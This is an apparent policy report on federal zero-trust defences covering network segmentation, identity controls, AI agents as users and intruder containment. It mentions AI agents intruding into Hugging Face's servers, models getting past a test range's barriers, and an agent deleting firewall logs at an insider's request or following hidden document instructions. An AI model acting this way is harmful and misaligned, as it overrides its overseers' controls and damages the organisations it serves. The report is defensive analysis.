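| With a management server that opens all connections itself | 50,000 | 5.0% | 49 | 1,000 |
| With a management server that machines can also contact | 51,000 | 5.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Within reach" includes machines that an intruder could get to through other machines. The intruder would still need a credential or a software flaw to take over each machine along the way. In the last row, the network would block about 95% of direct connections, but an intruder on any laptop could attack the management server and, if that succeeded, go on to any other segment.

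This makes segmentation hard to sum up in one number. In *How segmented is my network?*, Dube (2026) proposes measuring the share of machine pairs that policy forbids from communicating. Dube counts each pair once, so 1,000 machines have 499,500 pairs. The network with sealed segments scores 95.1%, and adding the management server lowers its score only to 94.9%. Dube acknowledges that the measure ignores movement through intermediate machines.

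The measure is still useful because it requires few tests. An agency that tests 97 randomly chosen pairs can estimate its score to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether it has 1,000 machines or 100,000. That is enough to discover that a supposedly segmented network is nearly flat. But in the example, 97 random pairs have only about an 18% chance of including the management server, so the agency would have to examine such servers separately.

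### Services that cross the barriers

Every permitted service is a possible route for an intruder. Even without a management server, 19 two-way connections could link the 20 segments in a chain. An intruder able to take over the machines at each link could move from one end to the other.

Update servers, backup systems and monitoring tools are especially dangerous because they have to reach many machines. A backup system can usually overwrite files as well as read them, since it must restore them. Monitoring tools may log in to each machine with a powerful account, as the security scanner did in SILENTSHIELD. File-transfer services take files from less trusted networks and pass them to programs that open them. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers in roughly this way.

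These services need the strictest limits in the network, starting with which side opens the connection. If the management server contacts the laptops and accepts no connections from them, an intruder on a laptop cannot attack the server directly (third row of the table). Administrators should be able to reach the server only by their dedicated route, or the intruder may get in through an ordinary office computer.

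An agency can also divide the service. Four management servers, each responsible for five segments, would limit an intruder who took over one to 250 machines. The agency would have to patch and watch four servers instead of one, and the benefit would disappear if all four accepted the same administrator password. The agency can divide backups the same way. Monitoring tools often need only read access, so administrators can remove their permission to change anything.

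### Introducing microsegmentation in four phases

CISA's guide advises agencies to segment one application or group of systems at a time. Each goes through four phases.

The agency first chooses a system. CISA suggests that beginners might start with one that is easy to move and turn to critical systems once they have some experience. This is a sensible way to learn, but an agency that runs out of money early may have protected only the systems that matter least. SP 800-207 also recommends gradual change, with the aim of protecting an organisation's most valuable data.

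In the second phase, the agency finds out what the chosen system depends on and what depends on it. Administrators can record the system's traffic, then ask its users what the recording missed. In the third phase, they weigh the security of possible rules against the work of maintaining them. Small segments restrict an intruder more, while large ones are easier to manage but need closer monitoring.

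The fourth phase is testing and deployment. The agency can first run the rules in a permissive mode, which raises an alert when a connection breaks a rule but does not block it. Administrators correct the rules until they no longer flag legitimate connections, then start blocking. Blocking is easy to put off, and one organisation that CISA's red team tested had not turned it on for its web server's filter.

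CISA describes how three unnamed agencies approached segmentation. The first mostly reused its existing network equipment and separated broad areas, such as servers and users, before trying finer divisions. The second rebuilt its applications with segmentation as it moved to the cloud, instead of copying the old arrangement. The third sent connections from branch offices and remote workers through a central security service, then switched off direct access to each application. It may have kept direct access for old systems that needed it, which would let an intruder bypass the service to reach the machines most likely to have unpatched flaws.

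The guide reports no measurements of how much harder these networks became to cross. CISA planned to follow it with a technical guide for the staff who carry out the work.

### Broken applications, cost and too many rules

Blocking a needed connection can stop a benefits payment or a hospital system, and administrators know they will get the blame. For *Why network segmentation projects fail*, Dube (2026) surveyed 400 US security practitioners who had worked on failed projects. About 85% agreed that fear of outages or disruption had limited how fully they could deploy segmentation. Similar shares said the rules took too much manual work and that they had not known enough about their own machines.

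The respondents agreed with most of the explanations offered, so no single cause can be identified from their answers. The survey also excluded successful projects, which may have had the same problems and overcome them. When Dube asked respondents what single change they would make, about 70% of the usable answers concerned ordinary project management, such as clearer goals or a realistic schedule. Dube works for Cisco, which sells segmentation products.

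Most connections in a flat network serve no purpose, which is one reply to the fear of outages. Dube's paper on measuring segmentation includes traffic records collected from real companies over several days. In the most connected of these networks, which had 1,447 machines, only about 10% of pairs exchanged any data, and in most of the others the figure was below 5%. An agency could therefore block the great majority of connections without disrupting work that week.

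Dube points out that disaster-recovery links and rarely used management connections can stay idle during a short recording of network traffic. Segmentation rules based on that recording would block them, and the agency might discover the mistake during an emergency. Annual jobs, such as preparing tax forms, pose the same problem. Administrators need to ask about these cases and keep a quick way to undo a change. They should also check the recorded traffic for anything suspicious before approving it, because an intruder already inside the network could otherwise get its own connections added to the permitted list.

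Agency officials told GAO that they lacked staff and money for zero-trust planning. Greg Bird, a deputy associate director at CISA, said in general terms that agencies could do a lot with tools they already had, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). The first agency in CISA's guide took roughly this approach, but reusing equipment does not provide the staff to map thousands of connections. TechIntelPro repeats a claim that Zero Networks cuts the total cost of microsegmentation by 86% compared with older products, but this is the vendor's figure for its own product and not a reliable basis for an agency's budget.

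The number of rules can also become unmanageable. Twenty segments form 190 pairs, and somebody has to decide what each pair may exchange. With 100 segments there are 4,950 pairs, and if each of 1,000 machines is its own segment there are 499,500. Most pairs will need to exchange nothing, and default deny blocks their traffic automatically, but the exceptions still accumulate. An administrator who doesn't know why an old exception exists will usually leave it in place.

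Administrators can make segmentation rules easier to maintain by writing them for roles, so that one rule covers every web server, and by giving each exception an owner and an expiry date. CISA also recommends managing the rules centrally, which makes them easier to check but turns the central tool into another management server. An intruder who controls that server can change the rules, and so may not need to cross the barriers between segments.

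### What experiments have measured

There is little independent evidence about how well segmentation works. Dube's review found that relatively few people study it directly. In one experiment from that review, researchers attacked a flat network and a segmented one, and the intruder moved less successfully where firewalls separated the zones. This supports the basic idea, but it does not show how much an agency would gain by increasing its segments from 20 to 100.

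*Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) describes a test of how intruders can get around a firewall, using a network of three machines. The firewall let one user, Alice, reach a protected server and blocked another, Bob. An attacker on Bob's machine tried seven ways of reaching the server through Alice's, and all seven worked. The firewall enforced its rules correctly each time, but the traffic came from Alice's machine and was therefore permitted.

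The researchers then added their own system, NetZone, which attaches each user's permissions to their traffic. When Bob's traffic passed through Alice's machine, it still carried Bob's permissions, and NetZone stopped all seven attacks. The test is a good demonstration of a fix for that weakness, although the inventors ran it themselves on a tiny network.

*Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) compared three attack programs, written by a language model, on six simulated networks. A program that searched blindly compromised its target in 80% of runs, and firewalls sometimes blocked its probes. One that took the firewall rules into account succeeded in 94.5% of runs. It succeeded every time on five of the networks, which implies a success rate of about 67% on the sixth. The programs finished each run in a fraction of a second and were far simpler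 than an AI agent on a real network, so the percentages mean little outside the simulation. The results still suggest that defenders should not assume an intruder will choose its routes blindly.

Red-team exercises are more realistic but have no comparison network. Separation is probably one reason CISA's testers never reached one organisation's industrial equipment, but they might have found a route with more time. AISI's Zero Energy range could have tested the barrier between outer and inner machines against the strongest models, but a router mistake let them past it.

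*Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) reports no observable slowdown after researchers installed microsegmentation software from the vendor ColorTokens on a network with one controller and three robots. A test on four devices is weak evidence about performance at an agency with thousands. A TechIntelPro article promoting Zero Networks cites a survey in which 96% of 145 IT professionals considered microsegmentation critical for defence, but the survey measured opinions rather than the effect on intrusions.

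A more useful experiment would be to run the same AI agent many times on copies of one realistic network that differ only in their segmentation, and count how many machines it takes over in each. This used to require many weeks of skilled human work, but a few hundred runs are now affordable at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

### How far agencies have got

In May 2021, an executive order required federal agencies to adopt zero trust. In January 2022, OMB issued memorandum M-22-09, which set specific goals for civilian agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. The memorandum requires agencies to "meaningfully isolate environments" so that an intruder who compromises one application cannot easily move to others.

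Bird said that as of September 2026, two years after the deadline, 90% of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had begun implementing zero trust and were well on their way. Adoption across the rest of the government was about 87%, Bird said. But an agency can begin by improving its logins while leaving its internal network almost flat.

GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026) found that only five of 22 civilian agencies fully addressed the planning guidance it checked. FedScoop's headline, *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026), overstates this result, because GAO assessed the agencies' plans, not how well their networks would contain an intruder. The five agencies may therefore have weaker barriers than the other 17.

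Some gaps in the plans still matter for segmentation. FedScoop reported that thirteen agencies had fully documented their zero trust progress on their most valuable and highest-impact systems, six had done so partly, and three had not done so at all. GAO told the Department of Homeland Security to complete this work. It also told the Department of Agriculture to identify everyone and everything that uses its systems. Without that information, administrators cannot write a reliable list of permitted connections.

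The Pentagon has a later deadline, the end of September 2027, for its components and supporting contractors to reach a "target level" of zero trust, and they must reach an advanced level by 2032, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*. The National Security Agency (NSA) publishes implementation instructions, and its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) breaks the target level into 42 capabilities and 91 activities. The complete plan has 152 activities, according to a companion NSA guide (2026). DISA's zero-trust system, Thunderdome, was running at more than 500 sites by June 2026.

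GAO's latest annual review covers 18 of the Pentagon's major business IT programmes, and two reports on it differ slightly. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs* said that six had no plan to implement zero trust by the 2027 deadline. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs* said that 12 were already implementing it and that three of the other six planned to. The reports could both be right if those three expect to finish after the deadline.

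The year before, GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found four of 24 programmes without such plans. The share has since doubled from 17% to 33%, but the number of programmes under review also changed, so the increase does not prove that the Pentagon is doing worse. Bird said that 20 of 24 major programmes had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025. If that figure comes from the same review, some of the 20 may have had only a plan. Outside checks may also be slow, because ExecutiveGov reports that the department had two approved assessment teams and was trying to add more.

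Meeting the target would not guarantee that the barriers hold. According to UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust*, the Air Force's Cloud One platform already used a zero-trust design when intruders reportedly reached its control plane. Stone and Satter disclosed that breach. Experts cited in Bernstein's *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (2026) said the case showed that zero trust is a moving target. Zero-trust specialist John Kindervag similarly called it a strategy, not a list of requirements to complete once.

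Kindervag is right that networks change and rules go out of date. But if people treat every breach only as a sign that an organisation has more zero trust work to do, nobody can tell whether the approach is working. Bird wants agencies to "stop proving that controls exist and start proving that they actually work". An agency could start by giving a red team control of an ordinary laptop, then of a management server, and counting the machines the team can take over from each.

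## How identity controls limit movement

A firewall controls which machines may connect, but it usually has little information about who is using them. If payroll clerks need the payroll server, the firewall has to allow connections from their laptops, including any laptop an intruder has taken over. The intruder's progress then depends on whether the server accepts the login and what the account is allowed to do.

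Identity controls can make credentials harder to steal, less powerful or quicker to expire. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, calls identity "the new perimeter", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*. That slightly overstates the case, because an intruder who exploits a flaw in a server may not have to log in. The agents at Hugging Face ran their first command that way, but most of their later moves needed a credential.

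### Logins that resist phishing

Many services ask for a password and then a six-digit code. A fake login page can collect both and pass them to the real site before the code expires, so these codes are only a partial defence against phishing.

Federal employees carry smart cards, known as PIV cards in civilian agencies and Common Access Cards in the military. The card's chip holds a private key that never leaves it. When an employee logs in and enters a PIN, the chip uses the key to sign details of that connection, and the server checks the signature. A fake site cannot reuse the signature to log in to the real server, because the signature covers the connection to the fake site. Passkeys and security keys provide much the same protection by signing the website's address.

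Phishing-resistant login methods prevent intruders from tricking users into giving up reusable credentials. OMB's 2022 zero-trust memorandum requires agencies to use these methods for staff and contractors. But if a system also accepts passwords, for example from employees who have forgotten their cards, an intruder can log in with a stolen password.

Deceptive emails in CISA's exercises gave the red team control of whole workstations, which smart cards would not have prevented. An intruder on a workstation can wait until the employee logs in with the card, then use the open session or copy the token the system issued after the login.

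### Keeping powerful accounts off ordinary computers

If an administrator uses the same account to read email and manage servers, an intruder who gets into the email can also reach the servers. If the administrator has a separate account for each, the intruder gets only the email account. But if the administrator uses both accounts on one laptop, an intruder on that laptop can capture the server account as soon as the administrator logs in with it, so the server account also needs its own machine.

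Many Windows networks extend this idea to three tiers. The top tier contains the domain controllers and everything that can control them, the middle tier contains ordinary servers, and the bottom tier contains employees' computers. Each administrator account may log in only to machines in its own tier. An intruder who searches a laptop or an old records server won't find a domain administrator's credential there, because nobody has used one on that machine. In the contractor example, this rule removes step 4, the move from the records server to the domain controller.

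Backup and update software that can change a domain controller's files also belongs in the top tier, though it is easy to leave out. The shared backup account in the contractor example breaks this rule, so the agency would need a separate backup account for the top tier, and preferably a separate backup server.

Tiers protect the domain controller better than they protect other machines, because an intruder can still spread within a tier. The rule also works only if people follow it, and the administrators in SILENTSHIELD did not always follow a similar one. Results on AISI's Zero Energy range suggest that even careful separation may not hold against the strongest models.

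### Access that expires

A stolen credential works until it expires or someone cancels it. If a token lasts one hour and an intruder copies it at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. The one-hour limit makes the token useless to a criminal who buys it the next day, but it does less to stop an agent that starts immediately. At the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent could take about 80 actions in 30 minutes, and if it stays on the employee's machine, it may be able to request a new token every hour.

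Most tokens also work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article on identity for AI agents, recommends tying tokens to a private key, so that a program has to prove with each request that it holds the key. A token copied to another computer is then useless unless the intruder has also copied the key.

Administrators can also limit how long an account holds its privileges. A standing administrator account is usable for all 8,760 hours of the year, while one that its owner activates for two hours a week is usable for 104 hours, or about 1.2% of the year. An intruder who steals the password and tries it once at a random moment will probably find the account's privileges inactive.

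This works only if activation requires something the intruder lacks, such as the administrator's smart card or a colleague's approval. If the password alone is enough to activate the account, an intruder who has it can do so at any time, and the 1.2% figure is meaningless.

An intruder already on the administrator's machine can also wait for the administrator's account to become active. If the account is active for the same two hours of each 168-hour week and the intruder arrives at a random time, an intruder who stays for *T* hours has a (*T* + 2)/168 chance, up to 100%, of being there for at least part of the active period.

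| Length of stay | Chance of finding the account active |
|---|---|
| A single moment | 1.2% |
| 8 hours | 6% |
| 46 hours, about the time Hugging Face took to shut the agents out | 29% |
| One week | 100% |

CISA's red team waited for an administrator in much the same way in SILENTSHIELD. It went undetected for five months, which would have included more than 20 weekly access windows. An AI agent loses almost nothing by waiting, so temporary access helps most when an agency can find an intruder within hours or a few days.

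Sharing machines weakens the protection further. If 20 administrators each use one jump server for two hours a week, at different times, an intruder on that server will find someone's administrator rights active for 40 hours a week, or 24% of the time. Granting narrower rights limits the harm an intruder can do while they are active. An administrator repairing the records server can receive rights on that server alone, so an intruder who takes over the session gets only those rights.

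### Accounts that programs use

Software that runs unattended, such as a nightly backup program, cannot insert a smart card or wait for a colleague's approval, so administrators have to restrict its service account in other ways. They can give each program its own account, remove any rights it does not need, and have other machines accept the account only from the computer where the program runs. An intruder who finds the credential on another computer then cannot use it from there to log in to other servers. Windows can also give a service account a long random password and change it automatically, which makes the password impractical to guess.

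If the security scanner in SILENTSHIELD had logged in with a cryptographic key instead of a password, it could have proved its identity without revealing the key to servers that the red team controlled.

Deleting an unnecessary account is safer than restricting it. Excessive rights on the remaining accounts can cause a lot of damage, as the shared credential at Hugging Face showed.

### The keys that sign tokens

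All these controls depend on tokens being genuine. A login service signs each token with a private key, and applications check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who copies the private key can make tokens for every user it covers, without a password, a smart card or anyone's approval.

Foreign intruders once used a stolen signing key in this way to read government email, and took more than 60,000 messages from one agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The key belonged to Microsoft and was meant for consumer accounts. Microsoft's systems also accepted it for business accounts because of a fault in their checks, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Stronger logins at the agency would not have stopped the intruders, because they never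 logged in as the employees.

In September 2026 NIST (2026) published final guidelines, written with CISA, on preventing such attacks. They recommend that a service check four things before it accepts a token:

- that it trusts the key behind the signature
- that the right login service issued the token
- that the token is meant for this service
- that the token is still valid

The third check stops an intruder from using a token issued for the cafeteria menu to open the payroll system. For systems of moderate impact or higher, providers should keep signing keys in isolated storage so an intruder on an ordinary server cannot copy them. An earlier draft required special hardware to sign tokens for high-impact systems, but the final version also allows other forms of isolation.

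The guidelines recommend that a high-impact system use a signing key for no more than 90 days. A key stolen at a random point in that period would have 45 days of use left on average. One organisation that CISA tested had kept a key for a decade, so a 90-day limit would be a large improvement, but 45 days is still far longer than an AI agent needs. Isolation is therefore more important than replacement, which limits the damage from an unnoticed theft only if services stop accepting the old key.

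Cancelling a forged or stolen token can be difficult. Some services check tokens without contacting a central system, which is fast, but they may keep accepting a token after it has been cancelled. Short token lifetimes partly make up for this.

Agencies also depend on cloud providers to protect the keys. The December 2025 draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) acknowledges that agencies cannot always see enough of the services they buy to identify and respond to new threats. The guidelines are voluntary unless a policy or contract requires them, so an agency that wants a provider to follow them should require that in the contract.

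### Contractors who work on both sides

A contractor's employee who does federal work should have a federal account, a smart card and an agency-managed laptop. The contractor's management system cannot install software on that laptop, which removes step 1 of the contractor example. An infostealer on the employee's home computer finds no federal password to steal.

Some agencies may prefer to give contractors a virtual desktop, a federal computer that the contractors control remotely from their company's laptop. This is cheaper and keeps files off the laptop. But an intruder on the laptop can watch the screen and type into the session, so a virtual desktop does not block step 2.

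If an agency accepts logins from a contractor's own login service, it should limit who can log in that way and what access they get. Suppose the contractor has 5,000 employees and 12 of them work for the agency. If the agency accepts any employee, an intruder who takes over that service can enter as any of the 5,000, or invent another. If the agency accepts only the 12 and sets their permissions itself, the intruder has to impersonate one of them and gets only that person's access.

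The agency should also reject any claim by the company's service that someone is an agency employee or an administrator. It can require a federal smart card before granting administrator rights, and grant them only while there is a repair to do. This limits step 3 because the intruder no longer has constant use of the contractor's rights on the records server. A partner agency can protect itself at step 5 by limiting the logins it accepts in the same way.

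When a contractor's employee leaves, the company and the agency have to close every account and end every open session. Closing an account may not cancel tokens already issued. With a one-hour token, a dismissed employee could keep using the system for up to an hour, which might be long enough for deletions like those at Opexus. The safest time to cut access is just before the employee learns of the dismissal.

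Agencies should automate the closing of contractor accounts rather than rely on someone to email them when a contractor leaves. The SCIM standard lets one organisation's personnel system create and close accounts in another's automatically. As a backstop, each contractor account can expire on a fixed date unless a named federal employee renews it. If accounts expire every 90 days and the company forgets to report a departure, the account stays open for another 45 days on average. Expiry dates close forgotten accounts, but far too slowly to stop an angry former employee from misusing one.

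Suppliers' keys need the same treatment, as Barracuda learned from the key it had never cancelled. For each key, the agency can record which supplier holds it, what it opens, who at the agency is responsible for it and when it expires. The agency should regularly compare this list with the keys its systems accept, since a forgotten key will usually be missing from the list. Staff can then cancel keys that nobody has used recently, after checking whether any yearly jobs need them. The agency can also limit each key to the supplier's own servers, which makes a stolen key less useful.

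### AI agents as users

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April.

Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic key. The agency keeps a register of approved agents, and its systems refuse any agent or key not on it. People commonly lend agents their own logins, according to NIST. The Accenture employee reportedly did this. Systems then treat the agent as the employee, so checking the register does not stop it. A smart card makes lending harder because the employee cannot paste it into a chat window, but an agent running on the employee's computer may still be able to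 use open sessions. NIST therefore suggests running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can reach only what their work requires.

The agency also needs limits that do not depend on the AI model's judgment. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation has an agent install security patches and lets it change files almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Telling the model never to delete logs might help, but the model could misinterpret the rule, or hidden instructions in a document could lead it to make an exception. If the agent's account does not have permission to change the logs, the system blocks the deletion whatever the model decides.

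An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, because "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST adopted this separation in October 2026 as one of ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The joint guidance adds that a central policy service should check every request as it arrives. A system that checks only when the agent starts may keep accepting its requests after an attacker has taken over the agent. Agents should also receive powerful credentials only when a task needs them, and should not be able to raise their own privileges.

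Some actions are too risky to leave to an agent, even if its permissions allow them. ASD's ACSC and its partners want a person to approve actions that would be hard to reverse or would cause harm if wrong, such as deleting critical records or resetting a system. The agency should decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent left to decide for itself might not ask when it should.

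Approval stops working as a safeguard when employees get too many requests. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired employee accepts one. An agent that worked at the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion and asked before every action would produce more than 160 requests an hour, more than anyone could examine properly. If only one action in a hundred needed approval, the employee would get fewer than two requests an hour. Most of the protection must therefore come from automatic limits, so that people have time to examine the few requests that matter.

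If something goes wrong, investigators need to know which agent acted and who was responsible for it. NIST's principles call for a link from each agent to whoever launched it, and for a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. Tracing responsibility gets harder when one agent passes work to another. For example, an employee may ask an agent to prepare a report, and that agent may start a second agent to search a database. The record should show the whole chain, and the second agent should get only the rights it needs for the search.

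Nobody yet knows how to do all of this well. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an agency can apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what the agent will have to do. They also asked whether an employee should see an agent's summary of many documents if the combination is more sensitive than any one of them. The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST accepts that current standards and products do not fully satisfy its ten principles, and it plans to publish a practical guide with working examples.

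Restricting an agent's account also limits its movement only if the agent cannot find credentials with more rights. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain more rights. This could happen when an agency uses an agent to test its defences, the case that worried Bob Costello. The agency can give the agent an account that works only on the test's targets, but if one of those targets holds an administrator's password, the agent may be able to log in elsewhere as the administrator. Removing old passwords before the test would protect the agency better than giving the agent another instruction.

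Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources out of the project's first stage. An autonomous intruder of that kind will look for a credential that already works instead of registering or asking for approval, so the agency has to rely on the same controls it uses against human intruders.

### Old systems behind a login gateway

A gateway in front of a legacy system can check smart cards and modern tokens that the system cannot. An employee signs in to the gateway with a smart card, and the gateway uses a password it stores to log in to the old system.

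Suppose 40 clerks and one contractor use the old records server, and two applications and the backup software also connect to it. The agency installs a gateway for the 41 people. It changes their passwords on the server and stores the new ones only in the gateway, so any copies of the old passwords left in files stop working. It also has to block connections that bypass the gateway, or an intruder could try passwords on the server directly.

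The three programs may have to keep using old passwords to reach the server, because they were written to log in to it and not to the gateway. The agency can make the server accept each program's login only from the machine where that program runs. But an intruder who takes over one of those machines can still reach the records without a smart card.

The gateway also becomes a valuable target, because it holds the passwords for all 41 people and accepts connections from their computers. It needs prompt patches and the same protection as the other machines that hold powerful credentials. If the old server sends or receives passwords in readable form, an intruder on that part of the network could copy them, so its connection to the gateway needs encryption or a private cable.

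To save work, the agency might let the gateway use one shared account on the server. Everyone using the gateway would then have the same rights on the server, which would record all their actions under that account. Separate accounts avoid this if the server supports them. Otherwise, investigators have to match the server's records with the gateway's to find out who did what.

The server's own flaws remain, and an intruder who has taken over a clerk's open session may be able to exploit them through the gateway. A gateway that can interpret the old program's requests can block some unusual ones, but many gateways pass on whatever a logged-in user sends.

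The agency must also plan for gateway failures. If clerks cannot wait for a repair, an administrator will need an emergency account that can log in to the server directly. The agency can keep the account's password in a safe, allow logins only from the server's own keyboard, and change the password after each use. If the account also accepts logins over the network, an intruder who finds the password can bypass the gateway.

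## Detecting and containing an intruder in time

If an intruder finds the records server's emergency password and bypasses the gateway, the agency can still limit the damage by noticing the login and cutting the intruder off. Containing an intruder usually means disconnecting the machines it controls and disabling the accounts it has stolen. The agency succeeds if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to isolate < time the intruder needs to reach what matters

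The time an intruder takes to reach something important and the time defenders take to detect and contain the intruder are both measured from the initial foothold. The important asset might be the domain controller, a database or a partner's network, so an agency has to decide what it most needs to protect before it can determine how quickly it must respond.

### An intruder who needs three hours

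Suppose an intruder needs three hours, roughly the upper limit the FBI gave for some ARTEX intrusions, and sets off an alert on arrival. The security team reads its alerts once a day, then takes 45 minutes to decide what an alert means and 15 minutes to disconnect the machine. The team succeeds only if the intruder arrives in the two hours before the daily review, or about 8% of the time. The table compares this with other arrangements.

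| How the agency responds | Time from alert to isolation | Chance of containing the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read alerts once a day | 13 hours on average | 8% |
| Staff read alerts as they arrive, eight hours a day on weekdays | 1 hour during a shift | 30% |
| Staff read alerts as they arrive, day and night | 1 hour | 100% |
| Software isolates the machine automatically | 5 minutes | 100% |

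The weekday team contains intruders who arrive during its 40 working hours or in the two hours before each of its five shifts, a total of 50 of the week's 168 hours. In this case, automatic isolation does no better than people who are always on duty. It does better only against an intruder who needs less than an hour.

The table also assumes that every intruder sets off an alert. If the agency's software recognises only 60% of intruders, automatic isolation stops 60% of them and the daily review stops about 5%.

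Segmentation and identity controls slow an intruder down. If administrators stop leaving powerful credentials on the old records server, the intruder might need nine more hours to find another route. With 12 hours instead of three, the daily team's chance of containing the intruder in time rises from 8% to 46%. The team would need 25 hours to be certain of doing so. A blocked connection or refused login can also alert the team sooner.

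How long a barrier delays an intruder depends on the intruder. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. Under the assumptions above, a team that reads alerts once a day would always stop an intruder working at the older model's pace, but one working at the newer model's pace only 60% of the time.

### A Tale of Two SOCs

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for security alerts and responds to them. In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs* (advisory AA26-237A), which compares two red-team tests that it ran at the same time with similar methods. Both organisations had requested the test, and CISA named neither. One was a water utility, and the other belonged to the government services and facilities sector, which includes federal, state and local bodies.

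At the government organisation, the testers found a web application that still accepted its default passwords, and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that this gave them access to four workstations. A mistake in the system that issues login certificates then let them impersonate administrators. They also found credentials for three sensitive business systems in readable files, including cloud keys that never expired.

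The organisation's software raised real alerts, but they were among thousands of false ones, many rated more serious. Analysts looked at one of the real alerts, about a server that manages software on other computers, but dismissed it as false because they could not work out who owned the server or what it did. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that nobody had noticed the testers, who checked by reading the SOC's email and capturing its analysts' screens.

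At the water utility, three employees clicked a malicious link, and each click produced a medium-severity alert. The SOC isolated the workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Staff then examined the machines and reinstalled their software before returning them.

CISA still wanted to know what an undetected intruder could have done, so employees who knew about the test ran the testers' program on an ordinary internal machine. From there, the testers found a readable password for a service account with excessive rights and used it to take over the Windows domain. They also gained access to every employee's cloud email.

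The utility's SOC also caught parts of this second phase. The testers reached a machine that led towards the industrial equipment, but it could not connect to the internet to receive their commands, and staff isolated it. ComplianceHub reports that staff also blocked a stolen cloud account after an automatic alert, but the testers got into the email through a different account.

The government organisation's software detected the testers, but its staff never decided to act. They had no written procedure for passing on a suspicious alert and limited authority to respond to one. The organisation also had several security operations centres that used different tools and could not see each other's alerts. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits the utility's result to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the power to act,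 rather than to a bigger budget. WaterISAC serves water utilities, so it has some reason to favour this conclusion, but CISA also stressed clear authority and well-filtered alerts.

If a SOC gets 2,000 alerts a day and each takes five minutes to check, it needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If it can safely filter out 95% of the alerts, one analyst can check nearly all the rest. ITPro's *The perfect SOC* cites an ExtraHop report in which analysts spent 68% of their day sorting alerts and gathering data by hand, though ExtraHop sells monitoring products.

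Two organisations are too few to show which difference mattered most, and the tests were not identical. Employees at the government organisation might have opened the emails because they came from an internal address, which looks more trustworthy than an outside one. That does not explain why the SOC ignored the alerts that followed.

A response as good as the utility's might still fail against a persistent agent. Suppose a SOC stops 95% of footholds before they spread. If an intruder gains 14 footholds in succession, and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 51% chance that at least one spreads. The second phase of CISA's test shows how much a single missed foothold could expose. This supports the recommendation in eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that organisations test their response, internal accounts and cloud together.

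Neither organisation had a procedure for cancelling stolen cloud tokens. A copied token may keep working after staff disconnect the laptop it came from, so isolation has to include the user's accounts and sessions. The agency may have no power to disconnect a contractor's laptop, but it can still disable the contractor's federal account and end any open sessions. It should decide in advance whether an analyst may do this at night without first reaching the company.

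### Nine months at a Pentagon personnel database

Fast containment helps much less if the first system breached already holds what the intruder wants. This appears to have happened at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps more than 60 million records on troops, veterans, civilian staff, contractors and their families. A Pentagon spokesperson said a small number of unauthorised users had access to personal information there between October 2025 and July 2026 (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million*, 2026), a period of roughly nine months (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny*, 2026).

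The breach affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. The exposed details included Social Security numbers and, for some people, military jobs. Cybernews' *Pentagon confirms data breach* quotes a notification letter that attributes the breach to a flaw in a file-sharing system, where the personal information was unencrypted.

The centre discovered the flaw on 16 July 2026 and patched it immediately. The official account does not mention an alert about the intruders. Staff may therefore have found the flaw first and then learned from old records that people had used it. If so, monitoring missed the intruders for the whole nine months.

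The Pentagon has not explained who the intruders were, how often they used the system or whether they downloaded anything, according to Financial Express' *Pentagon security breaches*. The Pentagon says it has no sign that anyone has misused the information. Nothing published links the breach to an AI agent. Affected people began receiving letters in September, about two months after the discovery.

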